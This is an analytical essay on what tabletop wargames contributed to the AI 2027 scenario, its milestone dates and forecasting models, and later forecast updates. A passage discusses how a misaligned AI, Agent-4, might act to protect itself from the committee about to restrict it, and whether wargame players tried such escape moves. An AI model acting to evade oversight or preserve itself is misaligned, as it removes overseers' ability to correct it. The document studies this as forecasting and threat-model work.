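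RAND's most recent report, from November 2026, draws on 26 games about economic and social disruption, subjects that hardly appear in the accounts of the AI 2027 games. The RAND games were held between April 2025 and May 2026 with people from government, business and civil society. According to RAND, players in nearly every game warned that AGI could displace entire categories of workers and overwhelm safety nets. Players in the AI 2027 exercise have little time to discuss unemployment, because superintelligence is a few turns away and they may also face a war over Taiwan.

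## What the exercises contributed to AI 2027 and its dates

Kokotajlo and his co-authors had run about 25 exercises by the time they published AI 2027, but they have said little about what they took from them. The AI Futures Project lists wargames on the scenario's front page as one of five influences, along with trend extrapolation, expert feedback, experience at OpenAI and earlier forecasts that turned out well, but does not rank them. A Lawfare host who interviewed Kokotajlo and Lifland also said they had relied on the exercises, though he was probably repeating the authors' own description.

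The main earlier forecast is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in August 2021. More than a year before ChatGPT, he predicted chain-of-thought reasoning, American restrictions on chip exports and $100 million training runs. Kokotajlo could therefore write a good scenario without wargames, but that scenario mostly covered ordinary growth in AI capabilities. Alexander recounts in *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo had promised a sequel about 2027 and beyond, and later founded the AI Futures Project to produce it. The sequel also had to cover what governments and AIs would do once growth in AI capabilities accelerated.

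The authors wrote AI 2027 one period at a time. They began with the months up to mid-2025, asked what would happen next, and continued until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again, which they say they did many times. They had no particular ending in mind. They wrote the race ending first, then added the slowdown branch to show a more hopeful outcome as well, starting from roughly the same premises.

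A tabletop exercise proceeds in much the same way, a few months at a time, except that several people with opposed interests decide what happens next. A writer can keep the Chinese government passive to suit the plot, but the person playing China may decide to act.

The AI Futures Project's clearest statement about the exercises is in an appendix to AI 2027's October 2027 chapter, in which the committee is about to decide what to do with Agent-4. The authors compare guessing such an AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They could have asserted that the AI would find some way to win and ended the story there, but they thought this would lose much of the project's value. They write that their research and the exercises forced them to be "much more concrete than in usual discussions", and that this gave them a better sense of the strategic landscape.

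That credits the exercises with a way of thinking, but neither AI 2027 nor its appendices trace any event in the plot to a particular game. Kokotajlo and Lifland were more specific about their other research when a critic questioned how much the story owed to the models published with it. They tried to reconstruct the history, and Kokotajlo reported that they had put the figures for computing power straight into the story. He also said that early research on AI goals had largely determined what the AIs in the story want, and that the security research had confirmed that the theft of the weights was likely. He did not mention the exercises, but the question was about the models.

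### Where the dates come from

In the race ending, AI passes four milestones during 2027.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | the best human coder's work in AI research, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | the same for every cognitive task in AI research | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 |
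| Superintelligence | every cognitive task, much better than the best human | December 2027 |

The published argument for the first date starts from the length of coding tasks that AIs can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found that this length doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. The AI Futures Project calculated that if the trend continued to speed up, by March 2027 AIs could succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take a skilled person years.

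The result depends heavily on the trend speeding up. Suppose, for illustration, that in March 2025 AIs could do 15-minute tasks with that reliability. If task length doubled every four months, it would double six times in two years, and AIs could then do 16-hour tasks, or two working days of work. If the first doubling took four months but each later one took 15 per cent less time than the one before, 15 doublings would fit into slightly more than two years, and AIs could then do tasks of about four working years. After the first 12 months, the two projections would still be less than one doubling apart, so early data would not easily show which was right.

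The forecasters combined this trend with estimates of the gap between METR's tasks and real engineering work. They all put 2027 among the most likely years for a superhuman coder to arrive.

For each later milestone, they first estimated how long people alone would need to get there from the previous one by improving software. They then estimated how much AI would speed up the work and shortened the time accordingly.

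In the scenario, the step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher takes five months. Suppose people alone would need three years. Superhuman coders make OpenBrain's algorithmic progress four times as fast in the story, so the company does eight months' worth of work in the first two months. If the speed-up then rises to 8 for two months and to 12 for the fifth, the company does another 16 and 12 months' worth, for a total of 36. Only the fourfold speed-up comes from the scenario. The other inputs are invented, and different guesses would change the answer considerably. If the speed-up stayed at 4, the step would take nine months. If people alone would need six years and the speed-up levelled off at 12, it would take eight.

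In the story, the rise from automated research engineering to superintelligence takes about a year. The AI Futures Project thinks it could plausibly go up to about five times slower or faster, which would mean anything from ten weeks to five years.

The team chose its initial dates before it had finished these models. According to Kokotajlo, they first put AGI in 2027 because that was his own median, the date by which he thought it as likely as not to have arrived. He based it on arguments about training AI agents at larger scale and on a crude version of the later model. In a practice scenario that they later abandoned, they set the pace after AGI using a simplified version of a model by the researcher Tom Davidson. They then worked on the final scenario and its supporting research in parallel for months, using the timelines and takeoff models mostly as sanity checks. Later modelling and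 new evidence moved Kokotajlo's median to 2028. The team considered shifting the story by about a year, but decided that this would take a lot of time without really changing its implications.

### What a game can inform

The exercises are very unlikely to have produced these dates. The AI in them improves at the pace of the forecast unless someone interferes, so citing a game as evidence for the forecast would be circular.

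People can delay superintelligence, and wargames can help explore whether they would. A pause would delay it, and so might a war that stopped chip production. In the slowdown ending, American cyberattacks and the precautions they force on China slow Chinese AI research by about 25 per cent, and later by 40 per cent. A game cannot show whether those percentages are right, but it might help the authors judge whether a president would order the attacks. The dates in the race ending assume that nobody stops OpenBrain, so they are partly a forecast of politics.

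After April 2027, much of the plot depends on government decisions. In August, the White House considers giving OpenBrain the data centres of its American rivals, which would raise its share of the world's computing power from 20 to 50 per cent. Officials also ask the Pentagon to plan strikes on Chinese data centres. Some in Beijing want to steal the weights again, and others want to act against Taiwan. China also approaches American diplomats about arms control, without success. In October, the American government sets up the committee that oversees OpenBrain. It also considers replacing the company's chief executive, but backs off after employees protest.

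The authors could not extrapolate any of this from a trend line, so they had to use their judgement. The AI Futures Project says hundreds of people had already played through similar decisions in the exercises.

Some events in the scenario resemble events in games played before its publication. In Mowshowitz's November 2024 game, the American AI companies merged into one national project; in the scenario's slowdown ending, the president shuts down the AGI projects of five rival companies, and their leaders join OpenBrain. In Labenz's game, safety staff resigned and blew the whistle, and in the scenario a whistleblower leaks the memo about Agent-4. But the authors could have found these ideas elsewhere. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in a public dispute and called for more transparency, so he could have imagined a whistleblower without a wargame. Early drafts of the scenario may also have influenced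 the games, if the facilitators had them in mind when they set up the games.

The scenario also differs from the games. Labenz's players fought over Taiwan, but neither of the scenario's endings includes such a war. The scenario also treats the AI companies more simply than the games do, with one leading American company and the others three to nine months behind. The post *thoughts on ai 2027* objected that the real companies are much closer together and differ in important ways. One of the scenario's authors replied that they do not lump the companies together in their wargames. The author had come to think the race was closer than the scenario suggests, but still considered it a reasonable guess that in a few years one company would lead by a couple of months.

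| Part of the scenario | Where the authors say it came from | Likely role of the exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of the milestones | Kokotajlo's early estimate and several models | almost none |
| Each side's computing power | research on compute | none documented |
| What the AIs want | research on AI goals | none documented |
| Concrete detail about strategy | research and the exercises | documented, but only in general terms |
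| Government oversight, the merger of companies, treaty talks | no specific source | plausible |
| No war over Taiwan | no specific source | unclear, since some games included an invasion |

### An argument from what players did not do

Kokotajlo has cited the wargames at least once to defend a specific part of the plot, in his reply to a commenter who asked why Agent-4 does so little to protect itself in the slowdown ending. He had already considered this objection and decided not to change the story. He suggested that Agent-4 might be very good at AI research but not good enough at corporate politics to get its way, and that the committee might act before Agent-4 learned of the decision.

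When the commenter proposed specific moves, Kokotajlo called the objection the best the team had received, but pointed out that no player had tried those moves in the wargames.

This is hard to weigh because nobody has published how many games reached a comparable situation. If 25 independent games had done so and no player had tried the moves, one could be 95 per cent confident that players try them in less than about 11 per cent of such games. But only games with a misaligned AI about to lose its freedom are relevant, and if there were five of those, the upper limit would rise to about 45 per cent. Both figures also describe human players, who may miss moves that Agent-4 would find.

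The wargames are a better answer to the charge that the authors missed something obvious. If the people playing the AI had every reason to look for a way out and none tried these moves, it is understandable that the authors left them out too. The slowdown ending may still be unrealistic, and Kokotajlo accepted that part of the objection might be a reason to think it less likely.

### How the forecast has changed

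The title of AI 2027 makes the authors sound more certain of the year than they were. In November 2025, the AI Futures Project added a note to the front page explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later. If someone gives AGI a 15 per cent chance of arriving before 2027, 20 per cent in 2027, 18 per cent in 2028, and smaller chances in each later year, their most likely year is 2027, but their median is 2028, when the total passes 50 per cent.

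The forecasts moved later for a while. By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was late 2029. The group uses this term for an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) found that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. At that pace, the takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. With more data, they later raised the figure to about 75 per cent.

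By then, the forecasts were moving earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his forecast by a similar amount.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened the forecasts slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and tried to fix a weakness in the method. Nobody knows how long a task an AI must be able to handle to replace software engineers, or whether any finite length would be enough. They therefore also began to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers' work, by estimating how quickly the extra speed doubles. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, the extra speed is 0.5, and successive doublings would make them 2, 3 and then 5 times as fast.

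The largest change came on 10 November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration was due to AI. From this, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI was making overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4 per cent.

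Kokotajlo and his co-authors on the update now all think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their simple extrapolations put the superhuman AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their full model gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match the new speed-up, and a later date when they also require a smaller speed-up in May 2026. None of these methods draws on the tabletop exercises.

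The forecast is now close again to the scenario, in which the superhuman AI researcher arrives in August 2027. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI's contribution to research speed is five months ahead of the scenario. This is compatible with the lower grade for measurable progress, because that grade averages many different predictions.

Being five months ahead of the story in November 2026 corresponds to April 2027 in the story, when a session of the exercise normally begins. The comparison covers only one company's research speed, so it does not imply that China has stolen that company's best model. But players who start in April 2027 may soon be acting out decisions that real officials face at the same time, and the later start in the Montréal version could prove too late.

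### From forecast to recommendation

The AI Futures Project stressed in 2025 that it was not recommending either ending of AI 2027, and it promised policy proposals later. It published them on 9 July 2026 as *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it calls "the least bad plan we currently know of". The group says tabletop exercises informed this plan too, but again there is no public account of which ideas came from which games.

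Wargames may be more useful for testing a plan than for forecasting. To forecast what governments will do, the organisers need players who behave like real leaders, and it is hard to know whether they do. To test a plan, the organisers can tell the American player to seek an international slowdown and watch how the others respond. If China's player finds a way to cheat, or refuses an offer that the planners thought generous, this reveals a possible weakness in the plan. In the two games with unusually wise governments, an American attempt at a pause succeeded and a Chinese one failed. These results could have led the group to favour a deal led by America, but whether they did is not documented.

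In November, Lifland and colleagues called for a pause or substantial slowdown in frontier AI development, ideally an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They may have less time than they expected when they wrote the plan. If superhuman AI researchers arrive in 2027, real diplomats may have about nine months to negotiate, as China's player did in "Optimal China".
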